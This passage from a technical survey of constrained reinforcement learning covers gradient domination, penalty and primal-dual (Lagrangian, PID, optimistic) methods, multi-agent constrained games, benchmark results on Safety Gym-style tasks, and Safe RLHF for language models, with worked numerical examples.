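F and G must become concave under the same map. Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard if the maps may differ, even though each function still satisfies a form of gradient domination. Their reduction encodes integer programming by using constraints of the form z = cos(2πy) and an objective that favours z = 1, which pushes y towards whole numbers. In a smaller example with two variables, the goal is to find the point in a bent region closest to a target. Local search can stop at a corner 1.82 away from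 the target, although the best point is about 0.78 away. Gradient domination for the return and the constraint separately therefore does not guarantee that a stationary point is globally optimal. In a CMDP with a full table, gradient domination holds for every weighted sum of the two, because both are linear in the same occupancy measure.

Their proximal point method never needs to know c. From the current policy θₖ, it solves an easier problem in which it

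1. subtracts a multiple of ‖θ − θₖ‖² from both F and G, with a multiple large enough to make both concave,
2. loosens the constraint by a small amount τ,
3. and moves to an approximate solution that satisfies the loosened constraint.

Loosening the constraints makes each of these problems strictly feasible. Moving a fraction α of the way towards the optimum in the hidden variables improves the worst-case constraint value by ατ, and the squared-distance term offsets only an amount of order α², so some slack remains when α is small enough. The same move closes a fraction α of the gap to the optimal return, again up to an error of order α², so the final policy approaches the global optimum.

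For smooth problems, the method needs on the order of ε⁻² gradient and function evaluations without any constraint qualification, and on the order of 1/(sε) if some policy satisfies the constraints with slack s. For nonsmooth problems, it needs on the order of ε⁻³. All three rates ignore logarithmic factors. They also assume direct access to gradients and function values, so an agent that must estimate these from trajectories needs more data.

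Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, extend the idea to sampled trajectories. Their agent tries to spread its visits as evenly as possible, measured by the entropy of the occupancy measure, while it respects a limit on cost or on its distance from an expert's behaviour. They maximise

F(θ) − β · max(0, −G(θ))²

by gradient ascent. Entropy isn't a sum of rewards, so at each step the agent first estimates x from a batch of trajectories. It then uses the derivative of the penalised objective with respect to x(s, a) as a temporary reward for that pair. Rarely visited pairs earn more, and the ordinary policy gradient formula does the rest.

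As the previous section showed, a quadratic penalty leaves some violation when the constraint limits the objective. With a zero duality gap, the violation v of a policy within ε of the best penalised value satisfies βv² ≤ μ*v + ε, so a penalty weight β of order 1/ε is enough to keep v at or below ε. For example, if μ* = 1 and ε = 0.01, β = 200 keeps v at or below 0.01. Wolf and colleagues prove that after about ε⁻² iterations, the last policy has, in expectation, an entropy within ε of the best and a violation of at most ε.

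Each iteration uses about ε⁻⁴ trajectories, so the total is on the order of ε⁻⁶, or about a trillion for ε = 0.01. They expect this number can be reduced. In their grid-world experiments, raising β from 0.005 to 100 delayed convergence from about 2,200 to 10,000 training epochs. Once β was large enough to make the policy feasible, further increases hardly changed the final entropy.

### Shared parameters and limited networks

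Wolf and colleagues state their theorem for general softmax policies, but their conditions exclude many networks. The map from θ to the occupancy measure must be locally invertible, and the policy class must allow a small straight-line step from any policy's occupancy measure towards the optimal one. They verify these conditions for a softmax table with one entry per state fixed at zero and the others bounded, and a starting distribution that includes every state. Fixing one entry removes the redundancy of an ordinary softmax table, and bounding the others avoids its flat regions.

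A table with S states and A actions has S(A − 1) free probabilities. If a network has more weights than that, infinitely many settings near any given one produce the same policy, so the map from weights to policies has no local inverse. Fatkhullin and colleagues discuss generalised inverses that may relax this requirement. A network with fewer weights usually fails the other condition. For example, the two-step agent with a single shared probability can't move from BB towards AA in a straight line.

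The proof of gradient domination fails for the same reason. Step 4 moves the policy towards the best action in every state at once, which may be impossible when states share parameters. This is why the agent gets stuck in Bhandari and Russo's two-state example. When the agent always goes left, the best one-step improvement is to stay in whichever state it occupies. This requires different probabilities in the two states, which the shared parameter θ doesn't allow.

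For limited classes, the best available guarantees include an error that training can't remove. Agarwal and colleagues bound the shortfall of natural policy gradient for log-linear policies by a term that falls as 1/√T plus a term that contains

√(D · e/(1 − γ)³),

where e is the average squared error of the best linear fit to the action values. With D = 10, γ = 0.9 and e = 0.001, this is about 3.2, ignoring constants, for a return that can't exceed 10. An error of e = 0.00001 reduces it to about 0.3. The bound is informative only when the features fit the values very well or the optimal policy visits much the same states as training does.

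### Several agents

Independent agents have a restricted policy class even if each has a full table, because they can't coordinate their random choices. With the others held fixed, each agent faces an ordinary CMDP, and gradient domination holds for its table. A stationary point is then a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part, though several agents might still do much better by changing together.

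*Provably Learning Nash Policies* and related work study Markov potential games. In these games, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single potential function changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. When all agents share one return, that return is the potential. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) uses gradient domination for each agent to show that an approximate KKT point is an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium. The error grows by a factor of order D/(1 − γ) + 1, where D again measures coverage.

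*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the duality gap can be positive in these games. Treating the team as one agent with a large set of joint actions gives an ordinary CMDP, which has no duality gap. But its optimal policy may require the agents to coordinate their random choices, which they can't do when acting separately.

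A two-agent game from the 2023 version of *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* shows that dual methods can fail even without a gap. Each agent chooses once between a safe and a risky action. The team earns 4 if both take the risk and 3 otherwise. Taking the risk together costs 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.5. The best constrained return and the dual value are both 3.5, with μ* = 1. At that multiplier, however, the Lagrangian has several maximisers:

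| Joint policy | Return | Expected cost | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 3 | 0 | Nash equilibrium, but below 3.5 |
| Both always risky | 4 | 1 | Breaks the limit |
| Both risky half the time | 3.25 | 0.25 | Either agent can improve alone |

A small change to the payoffs opens a gap. Let the team earn nothing when only one agent takes the risk, and leave everything else as it was. If the agents take the risk with probabilities p and q, then

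F = 3(1 − p)(1 − q) + 4pq and G = 0.5 − pq.

The best feasible policy is p = q = 0, with a return of 3. The dual value is still 3.5, again at μ = 1. The agents could earn 3.5 if both followed one shared coin flip, but with independent flips, one agent would often take the risk alone.

This game also has a poor stationary point. At p = q = √0.5, or about 0.71, the constraint holds with equality, and a multiplier of about 2.76 satisfies the KKT conditions. The return is about 2.26, roughly 25 per cent below the best. The point is a local optimum, and neither agent can increase the return alone without violating the constraint. Both residuals are zero, so the pair is an ε-FOSP for every ε.

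A constrained Nash equilibrium can be worse still. At p = 1 and q = 0.5 the return is 2, and neither agent can raise it alone without exceeding the limit. If the first agent took less risk and the second took more, they could raise the return to 2.26 and stay within the limit. This equilibrium isn't a KKT point, because the KKT conditions use the same multiplier for both agents and so account for joint changes like this one.

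Alatur and colleagues avoid the dual problem by having one agent at a time solve its own CMDP while the others keep their policies fixed. They start from a feasible joint policy and keep it feasible throughout. With n agents, H steps per episode and known transitions, the method reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium within 2nH/ε rounds. It isn't guaranteed to find the best team return. In the modified game, if both agents start by taking the risk half the time, one of them moves to always taking it. The method then stops at the equilibrium with a return of 2, although the return would be 3 if both agents always played safe.

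## How do Lagrangian methods behave in practice?

In practice, Lagrangian methods often oscillate. The agent exceeds its cost limit, the multiplier rises until the policy is too cautious, the multiplier falls again, and the cycle repeats. The one-state example does this even with exact gradients. Its solution is θ = 0.5, μ = 1. If an algorithm updates both variables at the same time with a step size of 0.1, the updates are

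θ ← θ + 0.1(1 − μ) and μ ← μ + 0.1(θ − 0.5).

When the agent takes too much risk, μ rises, but θ only starts to fall once μ has passed 1. By the time θ is back at 0.5, μ is well above 1 and pushes θ further down. The pair circles the solution about once every 63 steps. Each step multiplies its distance from the solution by √1.01, or about 1.005, so the distance grows by 37 per cent per circle. From θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.9, θ reaches the edge of its range after about 330 steps. It then swings between 0 and 1, so the agent alternates between never and always taking the risk, while μ moves between about 0.46 and 1.54.

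A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't reverse it. With a step size of 0.01, a full circle takes 628 steps, and the distance grows by about 3 per cent.

### Why the average looks safe

The average policy can meet the limit while the policies themselves swing, because the multiplier keeps a running total of the violations. Each update adds 0.1 times the current violation, so after T steps

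average violation = (μ_T − μ₀)/(0.1T).

As long as μ stays in a bounded range, the right side shrinks in proportion to 1/T, however much θ moves. If the algorithm clips μ at zero, the right side is still an upper bound. In the example, the average violation after 1,000 steps is below 0.01, but the last policy, which is the one people usually deploy, may still exceed the limit by 0.5.

Drawing a stored policy at random for each episode achieves the average. However, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing every policy takes a lot of memory, and that any single policy in the mixture may violate the constraint badly.

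### Treating the multiplier as a controller

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a remedy from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier update is what engineers call integral control, because it responds to the accumulated error. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to its trend. A common version of the resulting PID update is

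μ = max(0, K_P · v + K_I · I + K_D · d).

Here v is the current cost minus its limit, I is the running sum of v (never below zero), and d is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The three constants K are the gains. The proportional term drops as soon as the cost falls, before the running sum shrinks, which damps the swings. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

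In the one-state example, K_I = 0.1 alone gives the outward spiral. Adding K_P = 1 shrinks the distance from the solution by about 5 per cent per step. Any K_P between about 0.1 and 9.9 turns the spiral inwards, and the oscillation grows outside this range. The range depends on the slopes of the return and the cost, which a designer usually doesn't know in advance.

Stooke and colleagues reported that PID multipliers performed better and were less sensitive to tuning on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a task with several constraints and got fairly stable costs only in a narrow range of settings, for example with K_I = 0.001. With several constraints, each multiplier changes the policy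 that all the others respond to.

### Making the last policy converge

A different group of methods changes the updates so that theory can guarantee the last policy. Ding, Wei and colleagues, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), propose two of them. The regularised method adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

F(θ) + μG(θ) + τ · (entropy of the policy) + τμ²/2.

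The entropy term rewards the agent for randomising, and the last term pulls the multiplier μ towards zero, since the algorithm minimises over μ. Together they add curvature in both variables, which damps the oscillation, but they also move the solution. In the one-state example with τ = 0.1, the algorithm settles at θ ≈ 0.596, so the agent exceeds its limit by almost 0.1.

Reducing τ to 0.01 cuts the violation to about 0.01. But it also weakens the damping so much that a step size of 0.1 produces an outward spiral again, and the step size has to be below about 0.05. This helps to explain why high accuracy takes so many steps. To bring both the shortfall in return and the violation of the last policy below ε, Ding and colleagues set τ in proportion to ε² and the step size in proportion to ε⁴. The method then takes on the order of ε⁻⁶ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, or a million for ε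 = 0.1. A designer can remove the remaining violation by training against a slightly stricter limit. In the example with τ = 0.1, a limit of 0.4 gives exactly θ = 0.5.

The optimistic method leaves the Lagrangian unchanged and steps along a prediction of the next gradient. In its simplest form, the prediction is twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The table compares the methods near the solution of the one-state example, with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1.

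| Method | Distance multiplied per step by | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates | 1.005 | Nowhere |
| Proportional term, K_P = 1 | 0.949 | θ = 0.5 |
| Regularised, τ = 0.1 | 0.979 | θ ≈ 0.596 |
| Optimistic | 0.995 | θ = 0.5 |

Ding and colleagues prove that the optimistic method converges at a linear rate for policies stored as full tables, so each extra digit of accuracy takes about the same number of steps. The constants in that rate depend on the problem. Lu and colleagues object that these constants may be unbounded, and that both guarantees for tables require the starting distribution to include every state.

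Lu and colleagues remove this requirement. Their method combines an entropy bonus with natural policy gradient, and needs on the order of ε⁻³·⁵ policy gradient evaluations if it first solves the problem accurately for the initial multiplier. With K policy updates per multiplier update, the order becomes (1/ε) raised to the power 2 + 3/2ᴷ, so three updates reduce the power to about 2.4. The result extends to log-linear policies if their approximation error is at most of order ε⁴, which is 0.0001 for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. None of these last-iterate theorems covers policies represented by ordinary neural networks.

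### What the benchmarks found

Most experiments with neural networks build on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the action probabilities. PPO-Lag combines PPO with an ordinary multiplier. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested PPO-Lag on four simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They first trained agents with fixed multipliers, using ten random seeds (independent runs with different random numbers) and 10 million steps per run. On the Goal1 task alone, they tried 25 multipliers between 0 and 7.5.

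The best fixed multiplier differed between tasks, and the return fell quickly above it. An automatically updated multiplier matched the best fixed one on two tasks and earned a higher return on the other two, Button1 and Push1. A policy that maximises the Lagrangian for a fixed multiplier μ and exactly meets the limit has the highest return of all feasible policies. So if the automatic runs also met the limit, the fixed-multiplier runs on Button1 and Push1 must have fallen short of the global maximum of the Lagrangian. Some of them may only have needed more training, since the Push1 runs hadn't fully converged.

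Spoor and colleagues then compared ordinary and PID multipliers over six seeds, with K_D set to zero. In the table, the best return is the highest return during training while the cost was below the limit. The violation columns give the share of time steps with cost above the limit after the agent first reached it.

| Task | Best return, ordinary | Best return, PID | Violations, ordinary | Violations, PID |
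|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 18.76 | Never reached the limit | 47.3% | – |
| Button1 | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The PID multiplier moved more smoothly on all four tasks but reduced violations on only two. Its controller gains may have been too small for Goal1. With K_I = 0.0001 and a cost 25 above the limit, the integral term takes 400 updates to add 1 to the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues tried only this one setting, so we can't infer much from the table about what a well-tuned PID multiplier could achieve.

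Some researchers suggest deploying the best policy from the whole run instead of the last one. This avoids stopping at a bad point in the cycle, but when many policies have costs near the limit, it favours those whose measured cost was low by chance. A designer should therefore measure the chosen policy's cost again on new episodes.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compare their own method with 11 others on nine tasks, with five seeds each. When the agent exceeds its limit by v, CSPO temporarily raises the multiplier by

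αv/‖∇G‖²,

where α is between 0 and 1. To first order, a move of length v/‖∇G‖ is just enough to bring the policy back to its limit, and CSPO aims for a fraction α of that move. The extra term works like a proportional gain that adjusts to the slope of the constraint. It vanishes at feasible policies, so it doesn't change the KKT points.

The next table shows return and cost on five of the tasks, again with a cost limit of 25. The figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

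| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | PPO with PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 at cost 23.7 | 21.8 at cost 22.0 | 6.4 at cost 25.1 |
| CarButton | 0.70 at cost 23.4 | 0.52 at cost 25.8 | −1.36 at cost 32.7 |
| Ant | 3,232 at cost 24.5 | 3,134 at cost 24.3 | 3,190 at cost 25.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 at cost 15.5 | 1,841 at cost 24.6 | 2,798 at cost 24.2 |
| Hopper | 1,692 at cost 7.1 | 607 at cost 22.6 | 1,579 at cost 21.4 |

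CSPO also returned to the limit faster than PPO-Lag after a violation, taking about 3 training epochs on PointGoal compared with about 7. But on PointButton it had more separate violations, 104 compared with about 83. Belouadah and colleagues also tuned α separately for navigation and locomotion tasks, while the table of settings doesn't show similar tuning for the ordinary multiplier.

The PID multiplier did badly on navigation and well on HalfCheetah in the same study, so a ranking of methods on one kind of task may not hold for another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report larger gains from a different controller, which also compensates for disturbances. In the best cases, it reduced violations by 74 per cent and average costs by 67 per cent. Once a policy in a CMDP meets its cost limit, however, a lower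 cost is no advantage in itself and may mean that the agent has given up some return.

Average costs can also hide dangerous episodes. On one task in *Saute RL*, the PID agent had a mean cost of 13.7 but a 99th percentile of 83. The unconstrained agent had a higher mean (19.9) but a lower 99th percentile (68).

### Step sizes and starting values

Spoor et al. and Belouadah et al. both ran PPO-Lag with a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a multiplier step size of 0.035. Both used the OmniSafe library, whose documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large value of either setting can lead to low reward and a small value can lead to constraint violations.

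Belouadah and colleagues varied the multiplier's starting value and the step size. PPO-Lag often became too cautious when the multiplier started high, and violated the constraint for long periods or had oscillating costs when the multiplier started low. Its stability also depended strongly on the step size. CSPO reached similar final results for starting values between 0.001 and 0.05, but at 0.1 it got less reward and left part of its cost budget unused.

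A slowly changing multiplier doesn't guarantee a steady policy, because the size of the policy's swings also depends on the ratio between the two step sizes. In the one-state example, the swings in θ are √(η_θ/η_μ) times as large as those in μ, where η_θ and η_μ are the step sizes of the policy and the multiplier. If the policy's step size is 100 times larger, the factor is 10, and an error of 0.05 in the starting multiplier is enough to make θ swing over its whole range.

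When there are several stationary points, the starting multiplier can also determine which one the agent reaches. For example, with the two-step agent that must repeat its action, a higher multiplier leads more starting policies towards the lower return.

Designers often set the cap on the multiplier by experiment too. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. The cap is the largest multiplier that, like all the smaller ones tried, keeps the mean return above 75 per cent of its value without a penalty. This rule limits the loss of return, whereas the Slater bound is meant to make the cap high enough for safety.

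### Language models with a limit on harm

Safe RLHF trains a language model to be helpful while limiting harm. It collects separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, fits a model to each, and trains the language model against these two learned models. Liu and colleagues say the method has succeeded empirically but has no guaranteed convergence rate. They also warn that the learned models can be wrong, particularly for responses unlike those the annotators saw. A language model can then satisfy the measured limit on harm while breaking the intended one.

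Liu and colleagues use human answers directly instead of learned models. For each pair of conversations, an annotator picks the more helpful one and the more harmless one. These comparisons provide information about differences in reward and utility, which is enough to estimate how the policy should change. Updating the multiplier requires knowing whether the policy is above or below its limit, which the comparisons don't show, so Liu and colleagues also ask whether a single conversation is harmless.

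They assume that a known, increasing function σ maps a conversation's margin of harmlessness to the probability that an annotator answers yes. If σ is the logistic function and 60 per cent of annotators answer yes for a conversation, its margin is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the assumed σ is wrong, the estimate of G is also wrong, and the multiplier settles at the wrong level.

The convergence guarantee is global but, like the formula for the cap, applies only to policies stored as full tables. For a language model with shared weights, the proof doesn't show whether training ends near the best policy or at a poor stationary point. To evaluate constrained training, an experiment would have to report both helpfulness and violations, measured with judgements that weren't used in training.

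### Do the experiments measure stationarity?

Spoor et al. and Belouadah et al. report returns, costs, multipliers and recovery times. Neither group reports a policy residual or a multiplier residual, so their results don't show how close the final policies are to an ε-FOSP.

Researchers sometimes infer that a method has converged because its policy is safe. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) treats meeting every cost limit as a sign that its method converged to a saddle point. But feasibility is only one of the KKT conditions. In the one-state example, never taking the risk also meets the limit, but it is the agent's worst policy.

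Published costs allow a partial check of stationarity. On Hopper, CSPO's cost of 7.1 is far below the limit of 25. If that policy is stationary, its multiplier must be close to zero by complementary slackness, so it must also be nearly stationary for the return alone. A designer could test this by reporting the final multiplier next to the cost.

Sampling noise makes the policy residual harder to measure. The squared length of an estimated gradient is, on average, too large by ν²/n, where ν² is the variance of one trajectory's estimate and n is the number of trajectories. With the earlier bound of ν² = 2,000 and a batch of 20, noise alone would give a length of about 10 at an exact stationary point. The dot product of two gradient estimates from separate batches removes this bias, but a precise result still requires many trajectories.

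### What differences between seeds can show

Two runs may have different returns because they reached different stationary points, because one needs more training, or because they stopped at different moments in an oscillation. The one-state example has only one stationary pair, yet stopping the ordinary updates at different times gives almost any θ between 0 and 1.

Agreement between seeds is also weak evidence that a policy is optimal. If every run of the two-step agent with shared probability starts near p = 0.4, every run ends at the worse policy. With few seeds, failures may not appear at all. If one run in five ends at a poor policy, five runs have a 33 per cent chance of containing no failure, and ten runs have an 11 per cent chance. An interquartile mean over five seeds also leaves out the worst run.

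Comparing methods can show more than comparing seeds of one method. On HalfCheetah, the FOCOPS method earned a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, using a network of the same size as CSPO's. The best constrained return is therefore at least about 2,871, and CSPO's return of 2,008 is at least 30 per cent lower. Showing that CSPO had stopped at a poor stationary point, and not just too early, would also require a small residual that stayed small with further training.

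### What the theorems assume and what was run

*CSPO* contains both a convergence theorem and experiments, so it shows the distance between the two within one paper.

| | In the theorem | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Smooth | PPO's clipped objective, which has kinks |
| Gradients | Exact | Estimates from batches of 512 and learned value networks |
| Policy step size | Proportional to ε⁴ | 0.0003 |
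| Multiplier | Between 0 and μ_max | At least 0, with no upper limit |
| Number of updates | On the order of ε⁻⁶ | 500 for the multiplier |

For ε = 0.1, ε⁻⁶ is a million, and the bound multiplies this by large constants. The theorem therefore can't explain why 500 multiplier updates were enough for good results on many tasks. Ding and colleagues' theorems for tabular policies also require a starting distribution that covers every state. A simulated robot that always starts in much the same position doesn't meet this requirement.

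The limits may also differ. The theory usually limits the discounted total cost, while the benchmarks report the undiscounted cost of whole episodes. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 has a weight of less than 0.007 in the discounted total but counts in full towards the episode's cost.

Even if the experiments met every assumption, CSPO's theorem would guarantee less than an ε-FOSP in one respect, because its stated conditions don't bound the multiplier times the slack. They bound the gradient of the Lagrangian, the violation, and the multiplier times the violation. In the one-state example, the pair θ = 0, μ = 1 satisfies these conditions exactly, although the agent never takes the risk and earns nothing. The pair's policy residual is 0 and its multiplier residual is 0.5, so its squared residuals sum to 0.25. An ε-FOSP requires that sum to be at most ε, so the pair doesn't qualify for any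 ε below 0.25.
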